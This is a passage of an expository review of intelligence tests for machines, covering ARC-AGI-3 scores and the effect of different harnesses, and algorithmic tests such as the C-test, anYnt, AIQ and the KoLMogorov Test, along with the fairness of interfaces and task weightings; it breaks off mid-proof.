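A different explanation is that secret tasks are not very novel when everyone knows what kind of tasks they are. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the earlier puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the hidden ones are close to ones the model has seen. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but the prompt mentioned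 neither ARC nor colours, so the model had clearly seen ARC puzzles before. It could have seen the public ones, which had been online for years, so the test doesn't show that it had trained on millions of imitations, or how much its score depended on them.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, but developers still know the grid, the controls, the levels and the kinds of knowledge involved. Knowing these seems to help a lot. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, for systems built specifically for these games, with a score of 72.56%. The foundation says that a system prepared this way doesn't demonstrate general intelligence, so it tests companies' models separately, without specially designed help. But it can't easily tell whether a company has trained its model on similar games. A high score could therefore reflect efficient learning of new games or long preparation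 for games of this type.

The same models have also improved on other tasks, which is weak evidence that their scores reflect more than preparation for small grid games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team linked the year's progress to AI's success with open mathematical problems, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team thinks both draw on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

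A low score on ARC-AGI-3, though, evidently didn't mean that a model couldn't solve hard new problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, when it scored under 8% on the benchmark. The contrast puzzled its developers, as they explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A study of how well scores on the test predict performance on a range of other tasks, which Chollet called for in 2019, would be more informative than a few striking cases.

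The most reasonable conclusion is that the models became much better at learning unfamiliar games, but the test can't show how much of this improvement was general. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra reached one. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. This is consistent with Chollet's view at the launch, reported by The Decoder, that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. On that view, success is necessary for AGI but need not be sufficient.

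The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs each new test around what people still do better than machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had criticised Detterman's proposed test battery for taking this approach. The foundation takes it deliberately, to measure the remaining gap. But a test made of tasks chosen because machines fail at them is a poor measure of machines' overall capability, and a machine that passes it has closed only the gap its designers had in mind.

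Scores on a new test format are better evidence of general ability than rising scores on a familiar one. By March 2026, AI systems had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, yet the leading models scored below 1% on the new games. If the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had measured a general ability to learn, more of that progress should have carried over, although the test setup also contributed to the low scores. The next change of format should come in early 2027, when the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4. High scores in the first week, before developers have had time to prepare, would be good evidence that the ability is general. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because the new test is supposed to require inventing new ideas, and a model might learn efficiently without being able to do that.

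## Tests built from the universal measure

Chollet used his uncomputable formula only as a guide when he designed his puzzles. Other researchers have stayed closer to the mathematics by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute and generating tests with a program. The earliest of these tests is older than Legg and Hutter's measure, which extends the same idea from predicting sequences to acting in environments.

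### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test (C for comprehension) in 1998. It consists of letter series that look like IQ questions, but a program generates them and grades their difficulty. The grade is a measure devised by Levin:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Here time(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, so doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one extra bit of program length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 30, while a 25-bit program that takes 16 steps scores 29 and so counts as simpler.

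Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Once we have a program that scores 30, any better one must be shorter than 30 bits and finish within 2³⁰ steps. We can therefore stop any program that runs longer, without knowing whether it would ever finish.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three sample items:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
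| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves three letters at a time. The second alternates between one series going backwards (a, z, y, x) and one skipping forwards (a, c, e, g). From the fourth letter on, the third repeats a cycle of steps: two back, one forward, no move, two forward.

The designers used a series only if its simplest rule had no exceptions and no other rule of similar complexity fitted the same letters. This reduces the influence of the reference machine, because small changes in the rules' complexities can't make a different rule the simplest. A sufficiently different machine could still change which rule is simplest.

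People took both the C-test and a standard IQ test, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report "a high correlation" between the two. This is good evidence that a preference for simple rules, defined without reference to people, captures part of what IQ tests measure in people. The designers also planned to test machines, but Sanghi and Dowe then showed that a small program could get ordinary IQ scores with a few tricks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test, too, covered at most part of intelligence.

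The program that grades the C-test is a more direct example of the same point. To find the complexity of a series, it must find the simplest rule, which also gives the next letter. With enough time it could answer every question, although it can do nothing else. It searches for rules and doesn't need a look-up table, so it isn't affected by Halmes's argument that a prediction test defeats such tables because there are infinitely many sequences.

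Such a search is slow. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over two trillion programs. Searching only the kinds of steps people use can be much more practical. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a program of this kind that solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test, which is above the human average. The mathematical packages Maple, Mathematica and WolframAlpha each solved between 9 and 12.

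The C-test leaves out the interaction that the universal definition includes. The letters are the same whatever the test taker does, so the taker never has to explore, plan, or give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

### An interactive test for any speed and any level

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design an "anytime test", which would be interactive, work for very slow and very fast test takers, and give a usable estimate whenever the tester stopped it. They first explain why a tester can't draw environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights.

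One problem is that simple environments repeat, since an environment with a complexity of one bit will turn up in half of all draws. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments of up to four bits would have about 95% of the weight, although this depends on the reference machine. They also doubt that an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels of complexity.

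Environments with long descriptions don't solve this problem, because the complex part may be hard to reach. Suppose an environment offers two actions at each step and becomes complex only after one particular sequence of 20 actions. An agent that acts at random has about one chance in a million of finding that sequence, and otherwise sees something very simple.

Many environments are also useless for testing, such as those that always give the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive. At every point, the agent must have at least two courses of action, each no longer than some fixed number of steps, that lead to different total rewards. The agent may still make an irreversible mistake, but its later actions must continue to affect its reward. Ordinary draughts fails this requirement because a player can reach a position where every move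 loses. It would pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

Legg and Hutter's limit on the total reward often leaves little to earn for an agent that needs time to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead allow rewards between −1 and 1 at every step and take the average. They accept only balanced environments, in which an agent acting at random has an expected average reward of zero.

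When the score is an average, a taker could cheat by acting at random until its average happened to be positive, then stopping. To prevent this, the test counts a smaller share of the actions if the taker stops early. If it performs 100 actions in the first minute of a ten-minute exercise and then does nothing, only the first ten count, so later lucky actions don't raise its average.

These tests define an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. This excludes environments that would keep the test taker waiting.

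The test starts with the simplest environments and one microsecond for each. After every environment, it makes two changes:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time = old time × 1.5

A taker at level 8 moves up to level 10 if its average reward is 0.5 and down to level 6 if it is −0.5. Takers can't raise their final score by failing on purpose to get easier environments, because the low rewards count towards that score. Dropping from level 12 to level 8, for example, requires an average reward of about −0.67. The final score is the average reward over all the environments so far, and the taker never sees the same environment twice.

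This design is ingenious, but its formulas favor fast programs over people. If each environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, a 20-minute test contains about 50 environments, and the first 38 last less than four seconds each. Someone who needs four seconds for each action gets zero in all 38 and can't average more than 0.24. A fast program can earn rewards in nearly all of them. The test would have to run for about a year and a half to raise the person's maximum average to 0.5.

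Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that speed is crucial in short tests, and suggest starting with longer exercises if the tester knows something about the taker. But they reject setting up the test differently for different takers, because the scores would no longer be comparable.

A second difficulty is that the score leaves out the level the taker reached. Adaptive tests for people usually base the score on the difficulty of the questions, because strong and weak candidates may both get about half of their questions right. Similarly, if a taker does no better than chance beyond some level, this test will keep it near that level, where its rewards average about zero whether the level is high or low.

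Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent test takers to avoid this, because complex environments also contain simple patterns to exploit at any level. They note that this has not yet been confirmed for their measure of complexity.

### People against a table of rewards

The anYnt project, which ran from 2009 to 2011, tried to put the theory into practice. According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the aim was for science to one day be able to measure apes, humans and machines with the same test. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes one of the prototypes.

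Each exercise takes place in a small network of cells connected by arrows. Two objects called Good and Evil move around the network. The test taker gets a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil, so to do well it has to work out how they move. Because Good and Evil follow the same kind of program, a taker that moves at random should average zero.

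The designers avoided a two-dimensional grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that would help them on it. People saw the cells on a screen, with symbols that had no obvious meaning, and programs received the same information as data.

The test has seven exercises, growing from three cells and 20 steps to nine cells and 80 steps. They total 350 steps, or about 23 minutes at the four seconds per action that the designers allowed for people. To keep the prototype simple, they left out the adaptive part, so the complexity and time are the same for everyone. Good and Evil also don't react to what the test taker does.

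The comparison was between people and Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. In separate tests, Q-learning's rewards varied with the complexity of the environment as the designers expected, and its results differed reasonably from those of a program that acted at random. But people showed no clear advantage over Q-learning when both did the same exercises.

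Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was on the right track but "still fails to capture some components of intelligence". They suggest several reasons. The exercises were simple enough for a table to handle. Even the largest network allows only 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 arrangements of the taker, Good and Evil. The exercises were also independent of each other, so people couldn't apply what they learned in one to the next. Nothing in the environments reacted to the taker, so social skills didn't help.

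*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests another reason is that Good and Evil follow simple random patterns, to which algorithms are better suited than people.

### Can the wrong winner discredit a test?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the test is not a good one because a good test ranks the more intelligent taker higher, and this one did not rank people above Q-learning. The argument assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, a premise that is easy to miss. But the test had to be valid for all kinds of takers, and its purpose was to find out how people compare with machines. If its designers already know the answer and reject any test that gives a different one, they are using people as the standard again.

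Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't guarantee the first premise either. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, so an even result could be correct on their definition.

The designers could defend the premise without treating people as the standard. People learn languages, build bridges and play thousands of games, while a basic Q-learning program does badly in any world too large for its table. This is evidence about performance across many environments, which is how the universal definition describes intelligence. Seven small networks with the same two objects are very weak evidence in comparison, so it is reasonable to suspect the sample when its results conflict with the broader evidence.

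This defence is sound but limited. The broad evidence comes from environments that people chose mostly because they matter to people, so it supports the conclusion that the prototype missed abilities that are useful in our world. The experiment leaves open whether those abilities would also count for much in a sum over all computable environments. It may also have found no clear difference only because 350 steps are too few to detect one.

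The explanations would be more convincing if the designers tested them separately. For example, if people do badly because they can't carry over what they learn, linking the exercises should help them more than it helps Q-learning. But if the designers keep revising the test until people win, they can't cite that result as evidence that the test works.

### Random programs as environments

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, published in 2011 by Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness, describes a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. AIQ generates environments by choosing program symbols at random until an "end" symbol comes up. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling gives them more weight without any need to calculate their complexity.

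The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. Each program reads the agent's recent actions. The first symbol it writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second is the observation. For example, the program "read, write, write" copies an action into both the reward and the observation, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest number.

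A random bit determines whether the test reverses all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. The test runs each program both with and without the reversal so that luck tends to cancel out.

To make the measure practical, Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, because they can't tell whether it would ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. They also discard programs with no read instruction or no write instruction, and they replace Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward with interactions of a fixed length.

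They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
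6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The others stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score, while increasing its memory length beyond eight made no noticeable further improvement.

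Legg and Veness also changed the reference machine. They varied the number of symbols from 2 to 20, made observations longer, swapped the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. But all of these machines are close relatives of BF, which Legg and Veness admit is "the first and only reference machine" they tried. The experiment shows that small changes needn't upset the ranking, but it doesn't test a machine that is built on different principles or one that someone has rigged.

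AIQ also gives some evidence of how much simple environments dominate. In a sample of 200,000 programs that met the conditions, slightly under 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and a substantial share had 20 or more. Ten symbols take over 30 bits to specify, so the sample looks very different from one in which environments of up to four bits have 95% of the weight. Some of the long programs may still behave like much shorter ones, but Legg and Veness can't tell which, because they know only the length of each program they drew. Many programs of 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

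The agents are now mainly of historical interest. The test would need changes before people could take it, because it uses 10,000 programs with 100,000 steps each. At four seconds per step, a person would need about 127 years to finish.

Like the anYnt researchers, Legg and Veness judged their test partly by whether it produced the expected ranking. Their expectations were easier to justify because some of their agents extend others. Q(λ) can do everything that Q(0) can, for instance, so a test that ranked Q(λ) at its best settings below Q(0) would be hard to trust. The anYnt researchers were comparing people with Q-learning, and neither of those extends the other.

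### Language models as compressors

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the idea behind the C-test to language models. They give a model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that prints it. The length of a correct program is an upper limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody has to compute the complexity itself.

Yoran and colleagues used speech recordings in three formats, Wikipedia text, and human DNA, about a megabyte of each, cut into sequences of 128 numbers. They also generated artificial sequences with random programs in a small language of their own, with operations such as counting up, repeating, reversing and interleaving. The main models were GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, all from 2024. These models wrote programs in Python and couldn't run them before answering. The researchers also trained smaller models, called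 SeqCoder, on up to a million artificial sequences and the programs behind them.

This table shows how often each model's program printed the right sequence:

| Data | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | SeqCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 69.5% | 0.0% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6% | 83.8% | 0.1% |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
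| Artificial | 33.3% | 44.7% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o's high figures for real data don't mean it found patterns. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, and found that over 95% of those for real data just repeated the input in some form, compared with only 20% of those for artificial sequences. Most errors came from misusing an operation, for example by repeating a number too many times. A current coding agent that could run and correct its program would avoid many such errors, so we would learn little about the agent from accuracy alone.

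The length of the programs is more informative. Even when GPT-4o's programs were correct, they averaged 1.3 to 1.9 times the length of the output of gzip, a standard compression program from the 1990s. The comparison is slightly unfair because Yoran and colleagues also used gzip to compress the Python programs, which it isn't designed for. SeqCoder's correct programs for artificial sequences were 0.56 times as long as gzip's output.

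SeqCoder's results show that a test based on Kolmogorov complexity can have the same weakness as an IQ test. A small model with suitable training did far better on the artificial sequences than much larger general models, yet it was almost useless on everything else. Ranking the models by the last row of the table alone would give the wrong order for every kind of real data. The artificial sequences are a narrow sample of what the theory covers, because they come from a language without recursion, which can't express every computable pattern. The real data are less narrow, but they still depend on what Yoran and colleagues chose to include.

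Like the C-test, this test has no rewards or exploration. It also ignores running time, except for a limit of five seconds per program, and it doesn't count the size of the Python software that a program needs to run.

Yoran and colleagues see it as an advantage that the test can never be completely solved. There may always be a shorter program to find, and testers can switch to longer sequences when models improve. But the possibility of a shorter program also makes a score hard to interpret. If models stop finding shorter programs for a stretch of DNA, they may have reached the limit of their ability, or the DNA may have no further pattern to find.

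## Whether one test can suit every kind of test taker

A test taker can fail because it cannot perceive the questions or communicate its answers. People assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Another patient, Scott Routley, could hear questions and answer yes or no through mental imagery that showed up on a brain scan. Both would have scored zero on an ordinary intelligence test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use these cases to introduce the wider question of whether one test could work for people, animals, plants, programs, swarms, and hybrids such as a person with pen and paper.

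### What makes an interface fair

The task must stay the same for every taker, so the tester first defines it abstractly, as information processing with a scoring rule, and then looks for a way to present it to each one. This applies even to takers that obviously lack the ability. A sudoku test, for example, should be able to give a flea a score even though fleas can't solve sudokus.

A fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task. If one test taker's interface reveals part of the solution and another's doesn't, their scores aren't comparable. One precise version of this rule requires a one-to-one translation between what the task sends and what the taker receives, so that each can be recovered from the other.

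Giving every test taker the same information isn't enough to make a test fair, because that information can be easy to use in one form and hard in another. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show an exercise from the anYnt test both as a string of characters and as a picture on a screen. A program can easily convert one into the other, but people would typically score much better with the picture. Giving everyone the character string would therefore favour programs.

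A one-to-one translation can also do the task for the test taker. Suppose the question is which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. An interface that writes every whole number as a product of primes would display 89 × 97, and the test taker would only have to copy it. Mathematically, the translation adds no information, since every whole number has exactly one such product. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that translations require computation and need further constraints, but they don't say what the constraints should be. A sensible limit would have to depend on the task, because factorising a four-digit number takes a computer almost no work but is the whole of this exercise.

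### The best score over all interfaces

Even within a single medium, such as a screen, interfaces can differ in timing and resolution. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, can note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people struggle to catch even one number in that time, and a plant would presumably need far longer. The tester should fix the timing when speed is part of the ability, as in a test of reaction time, but should look for the timing that suits each taker when the ability is sorting numbers. Resolution matters too. Dolphins use whistles to communicate and clicks to locate objects, and a listener has to analyse the two sounds at different scales to find their patterns.

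Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call a choice of timing and resolution a configuration, θ, and define the universal score as

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim (τ → ∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Here π is the agent, M is the set of tasks with their weights, and Θ is the set of configurations. Υ is the agent's score on some ordinary test that lasts for time τ, such as a time-limited version of Legg and Hutter's measure. In words, the tester examines the agent for an unlimited time in each configuration and keeps the best result.

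Suppose a memory task shows items for either 60 milliseconds or two seconds. An ape scores 0.6 at the shorter time and 0.5 at the longer one, while a person scores 0.1 and 0.7. If a test used only one exposure time, the choice of time would determine who ranked higher. Under the formula, the person gets 0.7 and the ape 0.6, which is the higher of each one's two scores.

Since the tester doesn't know the best configuration in advance, a universal test has to adapt to the taker. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sketch a loop in which the tester picks a task, a configuration and a length of time, runs the exercise, records the result, and uses the record to make the next choice. After a good result, the tester can keep the configuration and try a harder task. After a bad one, the tester has to guess whether to change the task or the configuration, because either could be the cause.

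The search may also never end. If there are infinitely many configurations, an untried one could always be better, so the tester can raise the estimate but never confirm that it is final. A low score could therefore always mean that nobody has found the right interface. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that researchers underestimated animals for many years in this way. Limiting the configurations to a finite set would make the search finite, but someone would have to decide which to leave out.

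A high score can also mislead if it is the best of many results, because it may be due to luck. A taker that answers 20 yes-or-no questions at random has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the tester tries 100 interfaces, the chance of at least one such score is about 88%. The unlimited testing time in the formula removes this luck, but a real tester has to repeat the test with the best-scoring interface and new questions.

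The test taker may also learn during a long search for the right interface, so the final score may partly reflect that learning. A tester can reset some programs after each attempt, but not an ape or a person.

### Takers that nobody understands yet

So far the tester has known who the taker is, how to reach it and what it wants. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo arrange tests in five levels of universality, according to how much of this the tester knows at the start:

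| Level | Timing and resolution | Medium | Rewards | Taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| 2 | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |
| 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Known |
| 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

At level 3, the tester can begin with tasks so easy that the taker may succeed by chance, then reward it and hope it starts to pay attention. At level 4, the tester must first work out what the taker wants by watching its habits and what it resists, as children do when they play with insects. This makes it hard to separate ability from motivation. A creature that never reaches the food at the end of a maze may be bad at mazes or may not want the food.

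At level 5, the tester doesn't know whether there is anyone to test. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is the standard example. A signal that repeats like a pulsar's has very low Kolmogorov complexity, and random noise has very high complexity. A message should fall between the two, with later parts that build on earlier ones. The tester could also examine the wrong thing, such as single insects when only the swarm behaves intelligently.

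Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test that works for every possible taker in the physical world and finishes in a reasonable time is "just a theoretical idea". They are more hopeful about restricted settings such as online games and social networks, where the tester knows at least some of these things. They also consider using an intelligent tester, such as an interviewer, who might find the right interface sooner. But an interviewer might not follow a clear procedure or judge fairly, so they prefer a test that adapts by fixed rules.

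### One model, two harnesses

Even language models can score very differently depending on the harness used to test them, though they should be comparatively easy to test because they read and write text and their developers publish instructions for using them. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

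The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal set-up. The model receives a record of the game and of its own visible replies, where it can write notes to itself. The harness discards the private reasoning behind each move and drops the oldest turns once the record passes 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record holds at most 42 full grids. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer offers. It preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations (compaction).

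The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores and total costs, to the nearest $100, for the top four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

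More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result. That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from how the adapter handled old moves. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

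Both scores compare well with people. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. This is well below 100% because the baseline comes from players who completed each level. The hidden games are harder, so an average tester would probably score no better on them. But people cost far less to run. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, compared with about $340 for Astra's best run.

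OpenAI's announcement caused some confusion about the figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.99%. These are close to the adapter scores at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting. Several other metrics changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a rival model's score on a mathematics benchmark, that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates.

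TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Without a retest, the improvement may be partly luck. Luck can't explain much of Astra's adapter score, since all four runs in the table reached at least 98.4%. A bigger problem was the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

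### Removing a handicap or supplying an ability

Before Astra's release, OpenAI argued that the Standard harness handicaps its models. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses both in its products.

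The comparison with people strengthens this case, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Putting them in Sol's position would mean erasing their memory after every key press and giving them a list of their moves with a few short notes.

The Standard harness also seems to break Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's fairness condition when it drops old turns, because it then hides information about the game that the player has already used moves to get. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, measured how much such a loss can matter. In 200 short episodes, a low-cost OpenAI model had to choose among ten options using a fact it had seen much earlier. It was right every time when it had the full history. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times in 200 if it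 couldn't.

The opposite view is that remembering what matters is part of learning an unfamiliar game, so a harness that handles memory supplies some of the ability being tested. In Lencevicius's episodes, a sentence inviting the model to write down anything it wanted to carry forward raised its success only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model correctly used the fact it needed whenever that fact was in its notes, but it wrote the fact down in only about a fifth of the episodes.

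ARC Prize created its Standard harness for a related reason. It wanted to test the model, not the people who build software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. TNW similarly argues that Astra's 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while the product on sale is a model.

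But unlike that hand-built harness, the adapter contains no strategy for any particular game, and it worked on games that OpenAI hadn't seen. If it supplied most of the ability, weaker models should also play well with it. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment but scored only 38.3%, on easier games. So the adapter lets a capable model use what it has learned, but most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

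Lencevicius also tried to find out which part of the adapter matters, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changing the harness one step at a time:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Reasoning preserved | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

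Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap, without preserving any private reasoning. This fits the view that the Standard harness hides information, although the model still had to write a good summary. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and preserving the reasoning raised it by more than that, so notes and preserved reasoning may partly serve the same purpose. The smaller differences between set-ups are uncertain, because Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and set-up, and two runs of one game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the adapter was known to help a lot.

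The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the adapter adds no knowledge of the games and gives the model something closer to the continuous memory that the human players had. The Standard score measures how well a model performs when it must select what to write down before it loses the rest. That skill is useful, but nobody has tested people on it, so the human baseline is a poor comparison for this score.

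Comparing models with each other is harder. ARC Prize defended the Standard harness by saying that a common set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's formula implies the reverse, that each model should use the interface that suits it best. The choice affects the ranking. These are the scores that Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results* give for three later models:

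| Model | Standard | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads with the common harness. Astra leads on best scores, but all three of those scores are so close to the maximum that the games hardly show any difference in ability. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

Using each model's best interface also favours whoever searches hardest for one. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Software can now do some of the searching, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had hoped. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), researchers let a harness change automatically in response to feedback from the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and found clear benefits. In one version, the agent's skills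 and tools changed as well as its memory. Such a harness can store what the agent has learned about those games, so a tester would need new games to tell whether a higher score came from a better interface or a better-trained player.

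## Whether a test can be fair when the tasks are unknown

Even after finding the best interface for each test taker, a tester still has to choose the tasks. If nobody knows which tasks will matter later, can any finite test rank two agents fairly?

Whether a test can be fair when the tasks are unknown depends on what "fair" means. It can mean that every agent gets the same tasks under equally suitable conditions, or that the ranking of agents stays the same however the tasks are weighted. Someone who fears disasters might call it fair to rank agents by their worst results. Someone choosing an agent for future work might call a test fair if its scores predict how well each agent will do on new tasks.

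### A ranking that reverses

Suppose agents A and B take tests in three families of tasks:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If mathematics has a weight of 0.6 and the other two families 0.2 each, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.50. If navigation has the weight of 0.6 instead, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.66.

Both versions of the test give A and B identical tasks under identical conditions, so equal treatment doesn't settle which version is fair. Giving every family of tasks the same weight doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on how the tester divides the tasks into families. With mathematics as one family, B leads A by 0.57 to 0.53. If the tester splits mathematics into algebra and geometry and again weights every family equally, A leads B by 0.63 to 0.53.

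The tester can rank the two agents without knowing the exact weights. A's lead is 0.5 times the weight of mathematics minus 0.6 times the weight of navigation, so A ranks higher whenever mathematics counts more than 1.2 times as much as navigation. But a tester who knows nothing about that ratio can't rank the agents from these scores.

A third agent that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 would dominate both A and B, meaning it would do at least as well as they do in every family and better than each of them in at least one. It would therefore rank above them under any weighting that gives each family some weight. Only dominance settles a ranking under every such weighting, because if A does better than B in even one family, A ranks higher when almost all the weight is on that family.

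### Why no agent dominates another everywhere

The third agent leads across only three families, and it could fall behind in a fourth. Among all computable environments, any agent that does better than another in some environments does worse in at least one other. An agent is called Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other agent dominates it there. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, including one that does nothing. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal in this class therefore doesn't count in AIXI's favour, as it once seemed to.

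Their proof assumes that some agent Q dominates an agent P and derives a contradiction:

1. Q does better than P in at least one environment, so at some point the two must act differently after the same history. Call the first such point step k.
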